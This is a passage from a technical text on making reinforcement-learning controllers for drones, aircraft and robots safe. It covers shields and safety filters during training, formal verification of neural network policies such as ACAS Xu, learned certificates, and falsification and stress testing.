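A shield can check every step of training because engineers use a safety rule and a finite-state model to work out in advance which actions are safe in each state.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the calculation as a game between the machine and its surroundings. The machine chooses an action, and the surroundings then choose the worst outcome that the model allows. The calculation runs backwards from failure:

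1. Mark every state that breaks the safety rule as dangerous.
2. Find each state in which every available action could lead to a dangerous state, and mark it as dangerous too.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.

The remaining states form the winning region, which is a control-invariant set for the model. In each of these states, the shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes stay within the region.

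Suppose a small fixed-wing drone flies east across a grid. It advances one column per step and cannot stop. It can head north-east (one row north), east (same row) or south-east (one row south). A gust may then push it a further row north. A building occupies rows 3 to 5 of column 4, and the air is clear everywhere else, including beyond the rows in the table. The table lists the headings the shield permits.

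| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (north) | NE, E, SE | NE, E, SE | NE, E | Clear |
| 5 | NE, E, SE | NE, E | NE | Building |
| 4 | NE, E | NE | None | Building |
| 3 | NE | None | None | Building |
| 2 | SE | SE | SE | Clear |
| 1 (south) | E, SE | E, SE | E, SE | Clear |

In column 3, the drone is already in danger in rows 3 and 4. From row 4 it can head north-east, but in still air it reaches row 5 and hits the building. From row 3 it can head south-east towards row 2, but a gust would push it back into row 3. In column 2, only row 3 is dangerous, because every heading from there could take the drone to row 3 or 4 of column 3. In column 1, the drone can still escape from any row.

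The shield therefore blocks a drone in row 3 of column 1 from flying straight on, even though the building is still three columns away. It allows the turn to the north-east, which is safe with or without a gust.

Engineers can place a shield before or after the policy chooses an action. A shield placed before gives the policy a list of permitted actions. The learning algorithm must then be able to ignore the forbidden ones, as versions of several common algorithms can. A shield placed after replaces a forbidden action and works with almost any algorithm. It can slow exploration, so it helps if the replacement resembles the action the policy chose.

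A worst-case shield can be too cautious. If gusts occur on only 5 percent of steps, a drone in row 3 of column 3 has a 95 percent chance of escaping to the south-east. A probabilistic shield calculates the lowest achievable risk of failure after each action, over a fixed number of steps, and permits the action if that risk is below a threshold. The risk can still build up, since the shield calculates it afresh at each decision. A drone that flew past 20 buildings, with a 5 percent chance of crashing at each, would have a 64 percent chance of crashing overall.

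*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulated delivery drone in this kind of wind. With a threshold of 3 or 5 percent, the policy learned faster and received more reward than without a shield. It also did better than with a threshold of zero, which forced the drone to take a long detour around a building.

Like other filters, a shield can't account for anything its model omits, and it can't correct camera errors, such as a wall classified as sky. The model can also become too large. Engineers can shrink it by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the delivery address, and current methods can handle billions of states, but even a coarse grid over the eight variables of a simplified F-16 would need far more. For such machines, training usually relies on the continuous filters described in the previous section.

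### Which action goes on record

When a filter corrects an action, the learning algorithm must record either the action the policy requested or the one the filter substituted. Suppose a policy requests a command of 1.0, the filter reduces it to 0.4, and the machine earns a reward of 0.8. The third option in the table subtracts the square of the correction, $0.6^2 = 0.36$, from the reward, leaving 0.44.

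| Record | Action | Reward | What the policy can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested action | 1.0 | 0.80 | Requesting 1.0 works well |
| Executed action | 0.4 | 0.80 | A command of 0.4 works well |
| Requested action with a penalty | 1.0 | 0.44 | Requesting 1.0 works less well than requesting 0.5, which would earn 0.79 |

The first record is accurate as long as the filter stays on, but it can't teach the policy to choose 0.4 over 1.0, since the machine does the same thing either way. The second record is accurate with or without the filter, but it doesn't show what a command of 1.0 would do.

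The learning algorithm may restrict whether training can use the requested action or the executed one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends attaching the reward to the executed action, so that the policy does not get credit for the shield's decision. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that some algorithms cannot learn from the executed action. Proximal policy optimisation, which trained Swift, learns from the actions that its current policy chose, so it needs the requested action. Algorithms that can learn from another controller's experience can use either.

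A penalty for corrections takes effect sooner than a penalty for crashes. It applies the first time the policy outputs an unsafe action, even if the filter prevents any harm, and it grows with the size of the mistake. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method without such a penalty, in which the policy trains through a filter and adapts because interventions affect its task performance. This is enough when a correction reduces the policy's reward, for instance by slowing a robot on its way to a goal, but in the example above the policy would keep outputting 1.0.

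Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested these choices on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and angle. They combined three changes to training: filtering every action, penalising corrections and starting each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The combination worked better than any change alone. Only 0.22 percent of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8 percent in ordinary training and 67 percent with the most effective penalty for violations. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could find no other solution.

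The three changes also improved the final flights, all of which used the filter. The policy scored up to 7.3 percent more than one from ordinary training, and its commands changed up to 75 percent less abruptly because it no longer kept issuing commands that the filter had to override. Its score was only 2 percent higher than that of the best policy trained on violation penalties. On a real quadcopter, the gain was at most 1.5 percent. The main benefit was therefore safer training, and the drawback was added computing time. In the first simulator, each step took about five times as long, although the policy needed fewer steps.

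### When a filter costs no performance

Engineers have often assumed that blocking actions during training must leave them with a worse policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this need not happen. Their theorem depends on what they call a perfect filter. Such a filter passes every action that is certain to keep the machine in the largest possible control-invariant set, and replaces every other action with one that is. The theorem makes these assumptions:

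- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- Every training episode starts inside the largest control-invariant set.
- The machine's behaviour and the reward formula do not change either, and rewards cannot be infinitely large.
- The learning algorithm would find the best policy for an ordinary task of this kind, without a filter.
- The same filter stays on after training.

Under these conditions, the machine never leaves the safe set during training, and the policy eventually performs as well as the best policy that is always safe:

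$$\max_{\text{all } \pi} V_{\text{filtered}}(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\text{safe } \pi} V(\pi)$$

$V(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, and $V_{\text{filtered}}(\pi)$ is the same quantity when the policy's actions pass through the filter. A perfect filter never alters a safe policy, so $V_{\text{filtered}}(\pi) = V(\pi)$ whenever $\pi$ is safe. An unsafe policy behind the filter behaves like some safe policy, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

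The hardest assumption to meet is that the filter is perfect. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing a perfect filter doesn't scale beyond six continuous variables. Practical filters also tend to intervene earlier than a perfect one would, as both Guardrails and the barrier-function filter did in the altitude example. With these filters, the machine can still stay safe throughout training, but the best policy the filter allows may get less reward than the best safe policy.

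The theorem also describes only the end result of training, which may take a very long time to reach, and its fourth assumption is optimistic about neural networks, so experiments matter too. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal among pillars or to circle quickly inside a square wall. One of their filters used a neural network to judge whether each action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods that used no filter. The other filter simulated a backup manoeuvre until the car stopped, which an aeroplane in flight could not do. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. Policies trained with either filter received at least as much reward as those trained without one.

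### Adding the filter only after training

Wu and colleagues tested adding a safety filter to a policy after training, which operators may want to do because they often have the policy first. The test was a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot had to reach the opponent's line first, and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

The researchers trained policies behind the learned filter and compared them with policies from four other methods, such as penalties for violations or a limit on expected cost. Adding the same filter to the other methods' policies after training made them safer but hardly better at the game. In the most striking case, the share of games without a violation rose from 69 to 92 percent, while the win rate rose only from 37 to 45 percent. The policies trained behind the filter won 77 percent of their games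 and avoided violations in 90 percent.

In a second version of the game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, the late filter sometimes made policies worse. Policies trained to avoid violations by ending the episode when one occurred won 68 percent of their games without the filter and 46 percent with it, and the filter made them no safer.

Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies kept requesting unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. Policies trained behind the filter had learned tactics that avoided unnecessary interruptions. Their reward had no term for this, but they adapted because an interruption at the wrong moment can lose a game. Such a policy is better for an operator than one that constantly triggers the filter, but it learns to avoid only the actions that the filter corrects. As the Road Runner experiment showed, training gives it no incentive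 to avoid unsafe actions that the filter misses.

The researchers also tested a real robot against a person, in ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. The robot scored in seven attacks and defended successfully in seven trials, compared with five and six for the best rival method. The robot violated safety in two attacks and one defence. The rival policies ran without a filter in these trials, so the results cannot separate the benefit of training with a filter from that of running with one. Differences of one or two trials in ten could also be due to chance.

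Another option is a filter that disturbs the policy less, such as the braking filter of Römer and colleagues. On real robot arms, policies trained without this filter succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts whether it was on or off. Where a machine can safely slow down, the operator may therefore not need to retrain the policy.

### Taking the filter away

A policy that has never experienced the results of its own mistakes may be dangerous without its filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding, using a barrier-function filter and soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98 percent of episodes.

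The researchers identify two causes. First, the filter turns many different requests into the same safe action, so a request to drive straight into another robot can appear as valuable as the swerve the filter substitutes. Second, the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy has no experience of them when the filter is removed.

Their remedy addresses each cause separately. The policy learns only from executed actions, so it does not credit the unsafe actions it requested with safe results. The researchers also construct states in which robots are about to collide, compute the action the filter would take in each, and train the policy to copy it. No robot has to enter these states during training.

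Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because it must consider every pair of robots at once. For 20 robots it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds. Policies that sensed only nearby robots and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. This is a strong result, but it is still compatible with a true collision rate as high as one in 600. Policies that observed the whole scene did worse, with collisions in up to 8.3 percent of episodes in the most crowded setting, so success evidently depends on details of the design.

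The researchers also prove a limit on how much harm small errors in copying can do. For robots whose command directly sets their velocity, suppose the policy never breaks the filter's barrier condition by more than $\bar\nu$. If a robot starts in the safe set, its margin $h$ then always satisfies

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate in the barrier condition. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and an error of at most 0.05 m/s, a robot can go at most 5 centimetres past its boundary, however long it runs. If the boundary includes a 10-centimetre buffer, it will not collide. To rely on this, an operator must know the largest error in all the states that the policy will visit, and a training loss gives only an average over the states that the researchers chose.

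Other evidence on dependence is mixed. In the quadcopter study of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, every policy broke the limits once the filter was off, including those trained without it. That test was unusually hard, because the figure of eight extended beyond the position limits and a policy could get more reward by following it too closely. Larger penalties for corrections reduced the violations. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that a policy trained behind the Blocker, with a penalty for each blocked action, attempted no forbidden actions once they had frozen it and removed the randomness from its choices. Both results suggest that dependence is worse when the policy is not penalised for corrections.

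Two policies with the same clean safety record may differ greatly in how much they depend on the filter. An operator can measure this dependence before relying on a policy. Engineers can run the frozen policy in the simulator with the filter off and count the violations. With the filter on, they can log how often it intervenes and how much it changes the policy's actions.

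## Proving properties of a learned policy

When engineers run a frozen policy with its filter off, they learn how it behaves in the situations that those runs happen to include. A proof covers every situation in a stated region, including those that no run has reached. In its basic form it states that

$$\pi(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $X$ is a region of observations and $Y$ is the range of commands the engineers want. For the aircraft descending towards its altitude floor, they might want to prove that the policy commands an upward acceleration of at least 12 m/s² whenever the aircraft is 100 to 150 m above the floor and descending at 50 to 60 m/s.

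A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a claim by searching for a counterexample, an observation in $X$ for which the command falls outside $Y$. If it can rule out every counterexample, it has proved the claim. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific case to examine. It may also run out of time, leaving the claim undecided.

### A network small enough to check by hand

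Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Consider a policy with one input and two ReLUs:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose the command $y$ must not exceed 1.5. A person can see that $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and so never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish this by calculation.

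The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. It is loose because the method treats the inputs to the two ReLUs as independent, although the first ReLU reaches 1 only when $x = 1$ and the second only when $x = -1$.

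Branch and bound tightens a loose bound by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always zero and $y$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the proof had failed on one half, the verifier would have split that half further.

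Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ cancels, which proves the limit without splitting. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so verifiers usually combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

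A solver-based method writes the network and the violation as one set of equations and inequalities, then looks for a solution. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving zero. Once the solver fixes these choices, only linear conditions remain. If the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, $y = x$, so a violation would need $x$ above 1.5, which is not permitted. If the first is inactive and the second active, $y = -x$, so a violation would need $x$ below $-1.5$, which is not permitted either. If both are active, $x$ must be zero, so $y$ is zero, and if both are inactive, $y$ is also zero. None of the four cases allows a violation, so no violation exists.

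A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A practical solver has to skip nearly all of them, and no known method can do so for every network.

### Collision-avoidance advice for uncrewed aircraft

ACAS Xu advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each kind of encounter and stored it in a table of over two gigabytes. This size raised concerns about using the table on certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. The networks learned by imitating the table rather than by reinforcement, but they choose commands in the same way as a learned policy.

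Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory and on how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out faults in a network between the tested points, and built a solver to look for them. The solver starts from values that may contradict some of the ReLUs and repairs the contradictions one by one. It splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often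 enough to determine the rest.

The researchers checked ten properties, half of which appear here:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
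| If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Across all ten properties, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 claims, found counterexamples to 36 and left five unresolved. The answers took about ten days of computing time in total.

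A person still had to interpret the counterexamples. The 35 networks that broke the second property behaved acceptably, because they strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. The violation of the last property was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so engineers would have to repeat any earlier proof about that network.

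Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu claims, with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. The set includes the strong-turn property on which Reluplex had timed out. Some of the gain presumably comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

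The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, as did the best tools the year before. It settled only 38 of 60 claims about a set of image classifiers that included deliberately hard cases. Another part of the competition uses an image network with 138 million weights, but each claim in that part concerns changes to a single picture. Network size is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be, because the difficulty also depends on how large the region is and how many ReLUs can switch within it.

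### From one decision to a whole flight

The proof about an approaching intruder covers only the network's advice, not what happens to the aircraft. It applies to aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart that fly almost straight at each other, with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The network's warning of a conflict is correct but may come too late to help.

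To prove that a machine stays safe, engineers have to include the machine in the calculation. Reachability analysis does this step by step:

1. Start with a set that contains every state in which the flight may begin.
2. Bound the commands that the policy can issue from that set.
3. Use a model of the machine to find a set that contains every state it could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the flight.

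If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, including between commands, the policy is safe from every starting state for that length of time. Like a filter based on reachable sets, the program encloses the true sets in simpler, larger shapes. The next step then starts from some states the machine can never reach, so the enclosure can grow further.

Bounding a policy's commands separately from the machine's position can make the computed range much too wide within ten steps. Suppose each command $u$ moves a machine from position $x$ to $x + u$, and the policy sets $u = -0.5x$, which halves the distance to zero at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, a program that bounds $u$ separately computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the command, and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. After ten steps its bound is about 58, although the machine is within 0.001 of zero.

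The program no longer records that the command always opposes the position. If it keeps the relation $u = -0.5x$, it gets the exact answer. Current tools preserve such relations as far as possible, but curved equations and ReLUs introduce a small error at each step, which later steps may magnify.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 control problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, using the same computer throughout. Two of the problems used policies trained by reinforcement learning. In one, a simulated robot had to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal area after six seconds. In the other, a spacecraft had to stay below a speed limit while approaching another spacecraft. The table also includes a quadcopter that had to climb to about one metre and stay there. It lists the three tools that tackled most of the problems.

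| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 nodes | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 nodes | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 3 of 64 nodes | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft | 4 | 2 of 256 nodes | 40 | No proof | No result listed | No proof |

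The robot's two policies are the same size and perform the same task. One learned from single states through ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other learned from whole sets of nearby states, which probably taught it to respond more evenly across each set. CORA had to split the starting region repeatedly to verify the ordinary policy and took about 180 times as long as it did for the other. A designer who expects to need a proof can therefore make verification much easier by choosing a suitable training method.

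The quadcopter result is impressive for a machine with 12 state variables, but it covers only flights that begin level and without rotation. Only the starting position and velocity vary, by up to 0.4 in each direction. CROWN-Reach divided this starting region into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a region 100 times narrower in each direction.

The spacecraft has a third as many variables, yet its problem remains unsolved. CORA's enclosure kept growing even though simulated flights looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of distance. The starting region also leaves little room for error, because at its nearest corner the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, just under the limit of 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach found a proof when the researchers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

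Long sequences of commands also make proofs harder. For a pole on a cart that receives 500 commands in ten seconds, CORA took 227 seconds and succeeded only after the starting region was shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each direction. Swift's racing policy has fewer nodes than the spacecraft's, but it takes 31 numbers as input, and an attempt in training lasts up to 1,500 steps. These tools probably cannot produce a proof about an entire race.

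### Certificates learned alongside the policy

A certificate replaces the long calculation with a condition that needs checking for only one step. A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers this number throughout a region where $V$ is below some fixed value, the machine stays in that region and approaches the target. In the example above, each step halves $x$ and so reduces $V = x^2$ to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the machine approaches the target on a flight of any length.

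A barrier function can serve as a certificate of safety. The run-time filters described earlier use one to correct commands in flight, whereas here engineers check beforehand that the policy's own commands never take the machine out of the safe set. If $x^+$ is the state after the policy's next command, they have to prove that

$$h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(x^+) \ge 0$$

They must also check that no state with $h(x) \ge 0$ breaks a limit. A machine that starts in one of these states then respects the limits after every step.

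People can rarely write down such a function for a complicated machine, so researchers train a second network to represent it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a common procedure, a loop between a learner and a falsifier:

1. The learner trains the policy and the certificate on sample states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
2. The falsifier, usually a solver or verifier, searches the whole region for a state where the condition fails.
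3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again. If it proves that there are none, the certificate is valid.

An operator who already has a policy does not have to train a new one. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a trained policy together with its certificate, penalising departures from the original commands to preserve performance. The proof applies to the adjusted policy, which the operator still has to test for performance.

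A learned safety certificate that looks good after training may still fail verification. The 2026 verification competition included 12 claims about such certificates, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. Refuting a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe, because a different certificate might work for the same policy.

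The main obstacle is the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster checking on six simulated machines, but states that the computation required for branch and bound grows rapidly with each added variable. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers machines subject to random disturbances, reached five variables in its scaling tests. If a verifier must divide each variable's range into ten parts, five variables give 100,000 boxes and twelve give a trillion.

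Reachability analysis could handle the 12-variable quadcopter because it follows only the states the machine might reach from a small starting region. A certificate has to hold throughout the region it covers, which is usually much larger, but its guarantee has no time limit. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for certification by training with bounds that are quick to compute, instead of exact checks that are hard to scale to deeper networks.

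### The machine and pilot in the model

Every proof about a whole flight depends on a model of the machine, and a seemingly minor assumption in that model can reverse the result. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a policy must bring a pendulum into a permitted range within half a second. Three tools modelled the policy as issuing a command every 0.05 seconds and holding it until the next one, and they proved that the policy succeeds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the command as changing continuously and found a starting state from which the policy fails. An operator can rely on the proof only if the real computer also holds each command for 0.05 seconds.

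A model may also have to include a person. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within a permitted range. In the tests, the intruder began about 130 feet below the aircraft, and the two had to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the advice maintains this separation if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, the aircraft violates the requirement. Neither result covers a pilot who ignores the advice or responds late.

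Some proofs use an approximation of the machine's equations. In another of the competition's problems, a small network replaces the equations of a quadcopter that moves in two dimensions. This makes the system easier to verify, but the result applies to the original equations only if somebody bounds the network's error. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes earlier work that adds such a bound when engineers have learned the machine's behaviour from measurements. As with a run-time filter, a gust or fault outside the assumed limits voids the guarantee.

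### Camera images and other observations

A proof covers the observations in its region, but it does not show that the sensors are accurate. For an altimeter, engineers can widen the region to allow for the largest error they expect. Katz and colleagues proved a related property for ACAS Xu. For each of several sample inputs, no change to the input below a certain size could alter the advice, although in some cases a slightly larger change could.

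Controllers that use camera images are much harder to verify because it is hard to specify every picture a camera might take of a runway. The competition reported by Ladner and colleagues includes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers placed in front of it a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then treats the two networks as a single network with four inputs instead of one per pixel.

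This makes a proof feasible, but only for pictures that the generator can produce. If its training images did not include standing water, the proof may not cover a picture that shows a reflection on the taxiway. Engineers can test how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, but such tests do not provide the certainty of a proof.

### Choosing the property

Someone also has to decide what to prove. The ACAS Xu networks showed that a policy can violate a property and still behave acceptably. Similarly, a violation of the VerticalCAS requirement need not be a near miss, because the requirement covers vertical separation during the first ten seconds, and the aircraft do not come together horizontally until 25 seconds after the start.

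The opposite mistake, proving a property too weak to keep the machine safe, is more dangerous. An example is the proof that ACAS Xu warns of a conflict less than a second before impact. The hazards and limits that operators write down before training are a better source of properties than whatever a verifier can settle quickly. If a tool cannot prove the property they need, engineers may shrink the region until the tool can, as the researchers did for the spacecraft. The operator should then either restrict the policy to that region or rely on other protection outside it.

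### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct answer.

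Rounding had also complicated the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell just outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly and recalculated the network's output with one fixed set of software. A result very close to a limit may still change on another computer.

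Changing the graphics processor reversed the outcome of some of Pope and colleagues' simulated dogfights, and an aircraft's computer may likewise calculate slightly different commands from those the proof covers. For a single command, engineers can allow for this by leaving a margin, for example by proving a limit of 1.49 when they need 1.5. For a whole flight, they have to include the possible error in every command, because each command affects the next observation.

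Verifiers can contain programming errors too. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 claims and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Vibecheck came second and gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by an AI system. A low error count is reassuring but not conclusive, because the organisers do not know the correct answer to most of the claims and can miss an error that no other tool contradicts.

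An operator can reduce this risk by running two verifiers from different teams. Ladner and colleagues have the more ambitious long-term goal of requiring each tool to write out a proof that a separate program can check. This checker could be much simpler than the verifier, so engineers would have less code to trust.

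## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

When a network is too large or a flight too long for a proof, engineers must rely on tests. Typical flights are poor tests for rare dangers because a manoeuvre that occurs once in 100,000 flights will almost certainly not appear in the first thousand. Engineers therefore search for failures deliberately, and separately estimate how often failures would occur in normal use. They can't take the estimate from the search because a good search finds failures far more often than ordinary flying would.

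### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification is a search for a flight that breaks a written limit. Engineers first write the limit as a margin, as they do for a run-time filter, but this one covers a whole flight. For an altitude floor, the margin $\rho$ is the aircraft's lowest height above the floor. A computer then looks for the starting state $x_0$ and the disturbances $d$, such as gusts, that make this margin as small as possible:

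$$\min_{x_0,\,d}\ \rho(x_0,d), \qquad \rho(x_0,d)=\min_{0\le t\le T}\big(H(t)-H_{\min}\big)$$

If the result is negative, the engineers have a failure they can replay and study. A failure may still exist even if the search doesn't find one.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each test consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds, with gradual changes in between. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which breaks the limit with a margin of about −0.2. A pass-or-fail test would record the first attempt only as a pass, whereas the small margin shows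 that the car came close to the limit and that similar settings are worth trying next.

The margin doesn't vary smoothly with the inputs, partly because the worst moment can jump from one part of the flight to another, so most falsification tools use search methods that don't use gradients. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose each test. After every simulation, the model received the margin, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the output values at the moment that determined the margin. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, and on six it usually found a failure at the first attempt. The names probably account for much of this success, since "throttle" and "speed" strongly suggest what to try. They might not help find a failure that depends on a quirk of a learned network.

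A badly chosen margin can hide failures. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins half a turn and drives off forwards. Language-model agents, rather than reinforcement learning, had tuned its schedule of commands. The simulator's built-in score included any turning after the controller had handed back control, and accepted a result within 25 degrees of a half turn. By this score, the best of twelve settings succeeded in 54 percent of trials. The researchers' test required the car to get within 10 degrees while the controller was active, and to have almost stopped spinning and sliding by the handover. None of the 96 trials with that setting passed, because the car typically turned only 158 degrees under control and then coasted round.

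To run fewer simulations, engineers often start with the most extreme conditions. In the J-turn study, a search started this way and then refined the boundary between success and failure, running 631 of the 1,152 possible trials. It found 181 of the 195 acceptable trials but missed two sparse groups of successes. It could also have missed small groups of failures.

Engineers also cannot assume that a policy that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. The 2025 study *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that this assumption failed for eight driving autopilots. In the J-turn trials, the controller did slightly better in simulated rain than on a dry road, although the tyres had a third less grip.

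### Finding the likeliest failure

The smallest margin may belong to a flight that requires absurdly bad luck. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable route to failure instead. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, a second program learns to attack the controller by reinforcement. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust or another pilot's manoeuvre, and earns the reward

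$$r=\begin{cases}\log p(x_t) & \text{for each disturbance along the way}\\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance, $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. The penalty for missing guides the program towards failures, and the logarithms guide it towards likely ones, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. The logarithms for three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each add up to −6.9, while a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 gives −9.2. If nothing else differs, the failure caused by three disturbances therefore scores higher.

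Lee and colleagues searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS Xa, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

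In one of these encounters, the system instructed a simulated pilot to climb, and the pilot took five seconds to respond. During the delay, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft and flew towards it.

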